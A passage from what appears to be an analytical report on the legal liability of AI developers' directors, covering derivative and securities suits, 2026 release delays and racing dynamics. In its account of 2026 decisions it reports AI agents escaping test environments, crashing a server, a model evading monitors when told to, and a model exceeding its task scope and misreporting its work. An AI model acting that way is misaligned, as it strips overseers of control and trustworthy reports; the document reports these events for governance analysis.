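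Delaware lets a company buy directors' and officers' insurance even for losses it could not indemnify. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and illegal profits, but typically only once a court has made a final ruling against the director. Both sides have a reason to settle before judgment, because a finding of bad faith could leave the director without insurance and the company with little to collect.

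Directors seldom pay anything themselves. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had personally paid damages or legal fees.

Insurers have begun to reconsider how much AI risk they will take. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a clause for directors' and officers' policies that excludes claims over almost any use, development or deployment of AI. An ordinary company might tolerate such a clause, but at a company that only develops AI it would make the policy nearly worthless, and outside directors would have good reason to refuse to serve. The largest developers do not publish their insurance policies, so investors cannot tell whether any contain such a clause.

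### Texas and Nevada

A company can avoid some of these suits by incorporating elsewhere. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies block derivative suits by stockholders who own less than a minimum holding. Nevada sets no such minimum, but it protects directors from damages unless they committed fraud or intentional misconduct, or knowingly broke the law.

| | Delaware | Texas | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
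| Minimum holding for an oversight suit | None | Up to 3%, if a listed company adopts it | None |
| Demand on the board | Not needed if futile | Always needed, usually with a 90-day wait | Not needed if futile |
| Extra burdens on the stockholder | Must plead specific facts | A listed company can require her to waive a jury | A judge can make her post security for the defendants' costs |
| Records | A list of formal documents | Formal records; most emails and texts excluded | Financial records only for holders of 15%, and not at most listed companies |
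| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta | SpaceX | None of the five |

The Texas threshold is very high in dollar terms at a company as large as SpaceX. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, less than SpaceX was after its own, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). If SpaceX requires the full 3%, stockholders would have needed more than $39 billion of its stock to sue at its first-day valuation. Stockholders can combine their holdings, but even a large pension fund would need many others to join it.

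### The 2026 suits against Alphabet's directors

Two derivative suits filed in California in 2026 accuse Alphabet's directors of tolerating lawbreaking. In November Phil Rosen, a stockholder, sued 13 directors and officers over what he calls "an unlawful business strategy" in his complaint. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) summarises the allegations in *Rosen v. Pichai*, which include training Google's models on pirated datasets and taking people's voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings without the written consent that Illinois law requires. Rosen wants damages for Alphabet and better oversight of copyright and biometric privacy.

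The plaintiff argues that earlier cases put the board on notice, including a voiceprint or face-data settlement of $100 million. He calls the result a "tidal wave of litigation" (quoted in Eslinger, 2026). If the allegations are true, he has an advantage over the SolarWinds stockholders, because copyright and biometric privacy are governed by positive law. But a lawsuit against a company is only an accusation, and directors may honestly believe that the company will win. Much of the copyright dispute is about whether training on protected works is legal, so the directors could rely on legal advice, as Illumina's did. That defence would be weaker if the company knowingly downloaded pirated copies.

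*Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System v. Page* is about privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) reports that the pension fund blames Alphabet's board for losses that include more than $2 billion in costs from state actions over location tracking and Google's "Incognito Mode". The fund accuses the directors of providing only the appearance of oversight. The many earlier penalties should help it show that the board had been warned, but it still has to show that the directors did not try to fix the problems.

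Both suits are in federal court, but the judges will apply Delaware law to the directors' duties. Rosen's suit also includes a federal claim that the directors misled stockholders when asking for their votes. Neither suit had produced a reported ruling by late November. Apple's leaders face a similar claim in the *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed in August, which alleges that Apple trained its language models on a dataset of about 196,640 pirated books.

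As of June 2026, no derivative suit over a model release or an incident involving AI agents had come to public attention. Nonprofits have sued five developers amid concern about rogue agents, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, but they are not suing as stockholders. When Coleman and colleagues wrote that June, no Delaware court had issued a final decision applying the oversight duty to AI governance. They expect judges to apply the existing rules unchanged.

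One reason for the lack of suits may be that OpenAI has no public stockholders, and Anthropic's public investors cannot bring derivative claims over events before they bought their shares. A stockholder would also have to show that an incident had cost the company money. A break-in that harms another firm may not cost the developer anything until it pays fines or compensation or loses customers.

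### Suits over what investors were told

Investors can also sue on their own behalf if a company misleads them. Rule 10b-5, the general federal rule against securities fraud, requires them to show that the defendants knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result. According to Bot Mutiny, one proposed class action accuses Alphabet, its chief executive and its finance chief of misleading investors about when Gemini 3.5 Pro would launch.

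The law does not penalise a company for the delay itself. A company may announce a June launch in good faith and postpone it in May because a safeguard failed. It risks liability if its managers knew in April that June was unrealistic and kept promising it. Investors are much more likely to sue when the share price falls sharply. A complaint described by Glancy Law, a firm that represents investors, cites a one-day fall of 12.6% in Alphabet's Class A shares on 29 October 2026. Directors can reduce the risk by not letting management promise a date that depends on tests nobody has run yet.

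### Liability for a share-offering document

Directors face a stricter rule when their company sells shares to the public. The company must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors receive. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if, when it took effect, the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact or was misleading because it left out a fact. They can sue the company, its underwriters, everyone who signed the statement and every director at the time, even those who did not sign. They do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them.

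The company has almost no defence if the statement was false. A director can escape liability by proving that she investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the document was accurate. For passages that an auditor or other expert has certified, she need only prove that she had no reasonable ground to doubt them. The standard of reasonableness is the care a prudent person would take with her own property.

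Section 11 works much like a duty of care, but a director can breach it through ordinary negligence. She has the burden of proof, and an exculpation clause does not protect her, because it covers only breaches of duty under state law. A director who never asked how the company tests its models could be liable if the prospectus describes that testing falsely, although under Delaware law she would probably not owe damages for the same carelessness in approving a release.

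New directors also have to investigate. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), an outside director had joined a builder of bowling alleys about a month before it sold bonds to the public, and had relied on its leaders' assurances about the business. A federal judge held him liable for errors in the parts of the registration statement that no expert had certified. New directors of an AI developer would be in a similar position if they accepted the chief executive's word about its safety practices.

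The Securities and Exchange Commission considers it against public policy for companies to indemnify directors for this liability, so directors depend heavily on insurance. An outside director normally pays only for her own share of the blame, unless she knew that a statement was false.

### What section 11 adds at Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering had closed on 20 November. The registration statement took effect two days earlier, and a court would judge its accuracy as of that date. The company and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. The total is higher than the $81.3 billion in earlier reports because the underwriters used their option to buy more shares.

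Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It did not register those shares, so the buyers have no section 11 claim over them.

A buyer's damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below what she paid or $83, whichever is lower. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day, so she would have had no claim for damages then. If the shares were trading at $60 when investors sued, holders of all the registered shares could recover at most $23 a share, or about $25.9 billion in total. The defendants could reduce that amount by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall.

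Section 11 will become harder to use over time. Buyers must sue within a year of when they should have discovered the error, and no later than three years after the offering. They must also show that their shares came from that offering, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). This is easy while few other shares are trading, but difficult once early investors and employees start selling theirs. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic does not expect to raise more equity in the foreseeable future. If so, its directors may not have to approve another offering document for years. OpenAI's directors may have to approve one soon, since investors expect the company to seek a listing as early as 2027, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026).

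The rule also covers only the document's contents. A company could disclose in its prospectus that it may release models before finishing its tests, and investors would then have no claim under section 11 when it did. The disclosure would protect directors from that claim, but it may help a stockholder prove in an oversight suit that the directors understood the danger.

### Derivative claims in the United Kingdom

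A UK shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue a derivative claim. The judge must refuse if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim, or if the shareholders have validly approved what the directors did.

ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 Shell shares, tried to use this procedure against Shell's directors. It argued that their climate plan was so inadequate that it breached their duties to promote the company's success and to act with care. In *ClientEarth v. Shell* (2023), the High Court refused permission before the directors had to answer the claim in full. The judge said that directors have to weigh many competing considerations, and that ClientEarth had not shown that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's approach. He also suspected that the charity was more interested in advancing its own climate policy than in benefiting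 Shell.

A safety campaign that bought a few shares in a UK AI developer would face similar objections. Its case would be stronger if it could show that the company was breaking a specific law than if it argued that the board should have given more weight to catastrophic risk. An institutional investor with a large holding would find it easier to convince a judge that it was acting in the company's interest.

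### A suit over the ten-day release

Suppose the hypothetical developer is a listed Delaware company, releases its model in ten days and loses $3 billion when the model fails. A stockholder who owned shares at the time of the vote reads about the missing tests in a newspaper and demands the company's records. She should get the minutes and the papers the directors received before voting. She probably will not get the messages in which the chief executive and the head of safety argued about the launch.

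If the board's minutes show only a hurried oral briefing, a stockholder has good evidence of carelessness. But the exculpation clause covers that claim, so she cannot use it to show that a demand on the board would be futile. A judge would probably dismiss the suit, and the directors would keep control of any claim against the chief executive for his part in preparing the briefing.

A stockholder suing over an early release would have a much better chance if the board papers included a warning that the release would break the company's safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. Every director who read the warning and voted for the early release without legal advice could face a substantial likelihood of liability. The judge would probably let the stockholder sue without first asking the board to bring the claim, and the directors' insurers would come under pressure to settle.

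If the developer had listed its shares a month before the vote, people who bought in the offering might have a claim of their own. Suppose the prospectus said the company always completed its safety tests before releasing a model. If the company had already skipped tests for an earlier model, that statement was false when the registration statement took effect, and the directors would have to prove that they had investigated it reasonably. If the company first skipped tests for the ten-day release, the statement was probably true when investors bought their shares, unless the company was already planning to skip tests.

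## Release decisions made under competition, 2022 to 2026

No court has yet examined how an AI developer's board handled a release while rivals were preparing their own. The public knows about such decisions from company announcements, press reports and testimony at Elon Musk's 2026 trial against OpenAI. Most of this information concerns managers rather than directors.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4o

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said in a video deposition that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'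 distrust*).

Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and left after Sam Altman's reinstatement. Piedmont Exedra reports that she thought the nonprofit's structure could work only if managers kept the board informed. Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the directors lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed". She also accused Altman of dishonesty about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the board dismissed him.

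None of these witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. The verdict depended on how late Musk had sued, so it did not test their accounts. Still, all three say that managers left the board uninformed. OpenAI's managers may have thought ChatGPT too minor to mention, since they presented it as a research preview and had built it on an existing family of models. The New York Times reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared that another company would release a chatbot first.

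OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to finish their tests in about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The board set up its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, 15 days after the announcement, so it had no such committee to question the shortened tests before the launch.

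### Delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested

The best evidence that directors have slowed a release comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs that committee. He testified at Musk's trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also held models back on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, quotes the testimony and reports that Kolter recalled no pushback from the company.

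Kolter was under oath and describing decisions he had taken part in, so his testimony is stronger evidence than a press release. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, when or why, or how close a rival was to launching each time. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respected the committee's authority, or only that the delays were short and mattered little to them.

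Kolter testified before the incidents of that summer. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the escapes that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, so without such staff they depend heavily on the managers whose releases they review.

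### Delays and restrictions in 2026

Developers disclosed most of the known delays of 2026 between 18 August and 28 September.

| Decision | Date | Stated reason | Rival release nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | 7 April | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Meta's Muse Spark, 8 April |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Announced 18 August | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring | SpaceX's Grok 4.6, 12 August |
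| Anthropic pauses riskier training and outside cyber tests | Announced 31 August | To improve alignment and security | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in stages | 3 September | The model's hacking ability | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Disclosed by 15 September | Safety and security concerns | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
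| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | After an incident on 20 September | A model in training had reached the internet | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September |

Published accounts attribute these decisions to the companies or their managers, and none reports a vote by directors. Boards may have discussed some of the decisions in private. They also may not have needed to vote, since managers can usually approve a launch themselves.

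Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. A restricted release is a useful middle course for a board under pressure, because the developer can demonstrate its model and work with some customers without offering it to everyone. The model's capabilities still drew regulatory scrutiny, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on the day OpenAI launched Astra, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

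**The August pause.** On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The announcement did not mention the board, which would have had less than a day to meet after OpenAI reached its conclusion and before it published.

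On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI did not estimate the total cost.

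OpenAI's explanations for the slowdown differ in emphasis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had underscored their urgency. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems. The attack was probably the main trigger for the pause, and the discovery about Astra was probably a strong reason to prolong parts of it.

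OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and began releasing it on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing. The launch came 27 days after the first warning, but OpenAI's posts do not give the original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown. Initially, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced hacking work.

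The test results would have given a director good reasons both to release Astra and to hesitate. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for hacking help in one set of tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In another, the predecessor went after forbidden targets in 56% of attempts and Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI published both the favorable and the unfavorable results. It is not publicly known whether directors saw them before the launch. Under the duty of care, that would matter more than whether they made the right choice.

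Critics also doubt that OpenAI followed its own rules. In its framework, OpenAI said it would update the document before any model reached the Critical level, because the document did not yet specify the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI released Astra without making that update, and Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards the company used as "improvised at the moment of need". OpenAI maintains that these safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's general test. That may well be right, but without a standard written in advance, the people who wanted to release the model also decided what counted as safe enough.

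Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. RTVI's *Требования безопасности вынудили OpenAI отложить выпуск новой версии ИИ*, citing Bloomberg, attributes this explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who added that the model also fell short in telling users what work it had done. This is the clearest case of a developer withholding a finished model because of test results, and it came six days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. The commercial sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and was giving up an upgrade, not its only leading product.

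Besides the pauses in the table, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models, the first and largest stage of their training, by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. If so, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause that follows a break-in. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had explained who made the decision and whether the board or the trust took part.

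ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay of a model while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so his willingness to delay a model is weak evidence that Meta's directors could have stopped one he wanted to launch.

### Who stops a model and who restarts it

Managers must be able to stop a dangerous model without waiting for a board meeting. In November OpenAI described a control room that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Directors can contribute more to the decision to restart, which is rarely as urgent. For example, they could require the safety committee to read an account of what went wrong before a large training run resumes. When OpenAI announced that it had restarted its largest run on 28 August, it mentioned new safety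 and security requirements but not the committee.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before its public release. The results "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which leaves it unclear whether the committee sees every important decision or only those managers choose to send it. The Teligent ruling showed that a board takes a legal risk when it leaves this choice to managers.

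Companies also have more reason to publicise a pause than a decision to carry on. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed such tests three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed that weekend. The company disclosed these choices only because the attack led to an investigation, so there may be many others that remain undisclosed.

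OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" hacking ability, one level below Critical, and safety experts claimed that the company had skipped safeguards its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" the capacity to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this capacity. A director who knew of the dispute should have asked for a written interpretation of the requirement before the launch. There is no public record of whether any director knew.

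### Why the companies waited

Developers have delayed models while rivals were launching theirs, and some of the delays set the developers back against competitors. InfoCom reports that in late November OpenAI said stopping its training had hurt it competitively, and that it had done so without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI was arguing for common industry standards at the time and had a reason to stress the harm, but the claim is plausible because Anthropic and Google both announced new models while OpenAI's most capable ones were idle or just restarting.

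It is much harder to tell whether directors' duties influenced these decisions. OpenAI stopped training twice, each time after its agents had got out of a test or training environment. By late August, state attorneys general had written to the company about possible legal violations. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a disaster could have ruined the offering. Any sensible manager would have taken all of this into account, even without legal advice about the duty of care.

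OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed delays within about a month of each other, although their directors' duties differ. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, while Meta is an ordinary corporation. If these differences had mattered much, one might expect OpenAI to have delayed its models and Meta to have pressed ahead. The similar timing suggests that the companies were responding to the same alarming results and incidents, although three companies are too few to prove it. The comparison also cannot measure the effect of the duties that all three boards share, such as oversight, which may have led managers to report problems sooner.

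The delays with a known length were also fairly short. OpenAI's two stops lasted 14 and 11 days, and Anthropic put off pretraining for six weeks, compared with the eight weeks the hypothetical developer's safety team is asking for.

### What safety frameworks say about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written competition into the rules that their managers apply. On 15 April 2025, in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced a revision that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The reasoning is that once such a model is available, OpenAI's own precautions prevent less harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets several conditions. The company must:

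- rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards;
- judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce publicly that it is making the change;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause allows standards to fall step by step, although it does not allow a company to match the least careful developer. If one developer weakens its safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own to slightly above that level, and a third company with a similar clause can then do the same. The main limit on this is the need for proof. OpenAI says it does not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, so it would struggle to confirm that a particular rival did not.

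Under the framework, the advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. The clause does not require the directors to approve a relaxation in advance, but they would be wise to insist on doing so, because such a decision is plainly about safety and so they could not base it on stockholders' profits.

The clause seems to be still in force, since the April 2025 text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company would revise the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write a structured argument about a model's risks before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The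 November post describes these arguments as part of OpenAI's process but does not announce a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations in California and Europe, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Only the newer document is binding under SB 53. If it requires a safeguard and contains no exception for competition, OpenAI cannot use a clause in the voluntary Preparedness Framework to justify omitting that safeguard.

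On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A footnote in the policy's October 2024 version had already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

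A pause by one company may do little for public safety if its customers move to a more dangerous model. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and then none of them has to stop. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can wait without having promised to. Without such a promise, though, its directors have less to cite if managers decide not to wait.

Anthropic's directors approve changes to the policy, so they presumably voted on this one. If they did, approving a looser commitment to pause is the best-documented role that a board played in any of these 2026 decisions.

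### Using a competition clause in the ten-day case

Even if the hypothetical developer has adopted OpenAI's clause, its directors should reject the chief executive's argument that the rival's launch justifies releasing before the tests are complete. The rival has not released its model yet, so nobody can confirm how dangerous it is or what safeguards it has. Even after the launch, outside testers would need time to find out. The clause also concerns safeguards, while the safety team is asking for tests. Until those are complete, the company may not know how dangerous its own model is, so it cannot say which safeguards it could safely relax.

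The chief executive would have a better argument under a policy like Anthropic's, in which the company promises to wait only if it has a significant lead. A company whose rival is ten days from launching a competing model can hardly claim one. But he would need the board's approval to rely mainly on the claim that the rival's model will create the same danger anyway. The directors should ask him for evidence about that model, and he may have none until it comes out.

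## Whether liability can outweigh the gain from releasing first

A rough calculation suggests that the hypothetical developer's stockholders gain from an early release even when the public as a whole loses. Its figures are all invented and replace the earlier estimates for the same case. For simplicity, it assumes that the delay lasts the full eight weeks.

At $65 billion a year, the company takes in about $10 billion in eight weeks. Waiting would lose it 20% of that, or $2 billion. The model has a 1% chance of causing a major accident if the company finishes the tests before release, and a 3% chance if it releases early. The accident would do $200 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $20 billion in damages, fines and settlements. Victims, their insurers and taxpayers would bear the rest.

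| | Loss in an accident | Added expected loss from releasing early | Gain from releasing early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $20 billion | 2% × $20 billion = $0.4 billion | $2 billion | Release |
| Everyone, including the company | $200 billion | 2% × $200 billion = $4 billion | About $2 billion | Wait |

A board that serves only stockholders therefore releases the model and expects to make them $1.6 billion better off. The gain to society as a whole is harder to measure, because some of the $2 billion would otherwise go to the rival, while customers may value the model at more than they pay for it.

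If early release raises the chance of an accident by two percentage points, the company would have to bear $100 billion of the harm for its added expected loss to equal the $2 billion gain from releasing first. That is five times its share in this example and half of all the harm. If it still bore only $20 billion, early release would have to raise the chance of an accident by ten percentage points for the loss to match the gain. The directors cannot know whether the real increase is closer to two points or ten, because the tests that would best show this are unfinished.

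The calculation also treats lost revenue as lost profit, which is roughly right for a company that must pay for its computing power whether or not it uses that power. If the company could cut its costs by half the lost revenue, the break-even would fall to $50 billion.

### What the directors personally risk

By a similar calculation, the directors' expected liability is much smaller. Suppose that after an accident a stockholder's suit has a 30% chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, and that the directors would then settle for $240 million, close to the amount Boeing's directors agreed to. The early release adds 2% × 30% × $240 million, or $1.44 million, to the board's expected liability. That is about $206,000 for each of seven directors, before insurance, which would normally pay all of it.

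A director who owned 0.1% of the company would gain about $1.6 million from the early release, more than the added liability of the entire board. Even if a new law doubled the suit's chance of surviving, the board's added liability would rise only to $2.88 million. Damages would have little effect on her vote unless she had to pay them herself.

### What the calculation leaves out

An accident could cost the company far more than a court would order it to pay. If the company had a stock market value of $1 trillion, a lasting 8% fall would cost $80 billion, which together with the $20 billion in liability would reach the $100 billion break-even point. Losing customers' trust could therefore be a stronger reason to wait than liability.

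Careful testing protects a company from only part of this loss. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer that delays its release can therefore still be harmed by a rival's accident, and its rivals would share the damage if it rushed and caused one itself.

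An injunction that stopped the hypothetical developer from selling any model for a year would also cost it $65 billion in revenue, which adds $1.3 billion to the expected cost of releasing early. Damages and fines add another $0.4 billion, bringing the total to $1.7 billion, nearly as much as the $2 billion gain. Adding the whole fall in market value to this total would count some losses twice, because part of that fall would reflect the lost sales.

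Discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before a trial, may hurt the company even if it wins. Messages exposed in one suit can prompt several more suits, and senior staff may spend years answering questions about a launch.

Directors also risk their own reputations. Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani found in *Financial Fraud, Director Reputation, and Shareholder Wealth* (2007) that outside directors of companies that investors sued for fraud later held significantly fewer seats on other boards. A similar loss of board seats seems likely after a fatal AI accident, and insurance does not cover that loss.

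If the release would break a binding law, the directors may not weigh the profit from releasing first against the liability for breaking it.

### Why each developer's caution depends on its rivals

The $2 billion loss from waiting depends on what the rival does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precautions wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of precautions, and a disaster ruins everyone.

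The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. At an "enmity" of 0, a team is as happy with another team's safe win as with its own. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' abilities, the leading team can afford only so much caution:

precautions = lead over the second team ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, it takes precautions of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, it takes precautions of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

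Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams increases the danger. In a version of their model where nobody knows any team's ability, going from two bitter rivals to five can reduce precautions from half the maximum to a fifth. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another's abilities. A leading team that learns its lead is small has a reason to cut its precautions.

The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, whereas real AI developers overtake one another repeatedly. It also leaves out legal liability. If every team had to pay for a disaster it caused, the second team would be less willing to take risks, and the leader could be more careful without losing. If only the leader had to pay, the second team would compete as hard as before. Liability should therefore work better when it applies to all the competitors.

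The same is true of the ten-day release. Suppose the rival also waited, and the hypothetical developer then lost only 3% of its revenue over the eight weeks, or $0.3 billion. That is less than the $0.4 billion that releasing early adds to its expected liability, so even a board that served only stockholders would wait. Each board might be willing to wait if the other did, but both might release because neither could rely on the other to wait.

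### What Anthropic tells investors about competition

Anthropic acknowledges in its S-1 that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which quotes the passage, also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the last quarter. A delay is especially costly if a model earns most of its money before rivals replace it.

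NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee they will be correct. The filing adds that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures. It also presents more powerful models as necessary for making AI safer, which The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* calls a paradox.

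In its S-1, Anthropic does not promise to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, reads the filing as committing the company to accept embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with access much like an employee's, but treating any further slowdown as a job for the whole industry. This fits the company's earlier statements. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). In June the company said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if there were a way to verify a pause and other leading developers verifiably did the same (Gizmodo).

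Lawyers write risk factors broadly because leaving out an important risk can lead to a lawsuit. These passages are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic's directors would vote on a particular model, and the company did delay training new models by six weeks in 2026. But in them the company presents itself to investors as one that considers a long unilateral pause costly and of little use to the public.

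David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while conceding that capability could outpace safety.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

If two boards would both rather wait, they could agree to do so, but their agreement might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. This section of the main American antitrust statute bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

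Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could classify a joint slowdown as a bare limit on output, and that safety arguments would then probably not save it. The law firm thinks a court would take a very different view of companies that jointly funded safety research but set their own development timetables.

The US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, claiming that cheap work would endanger the public. The court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

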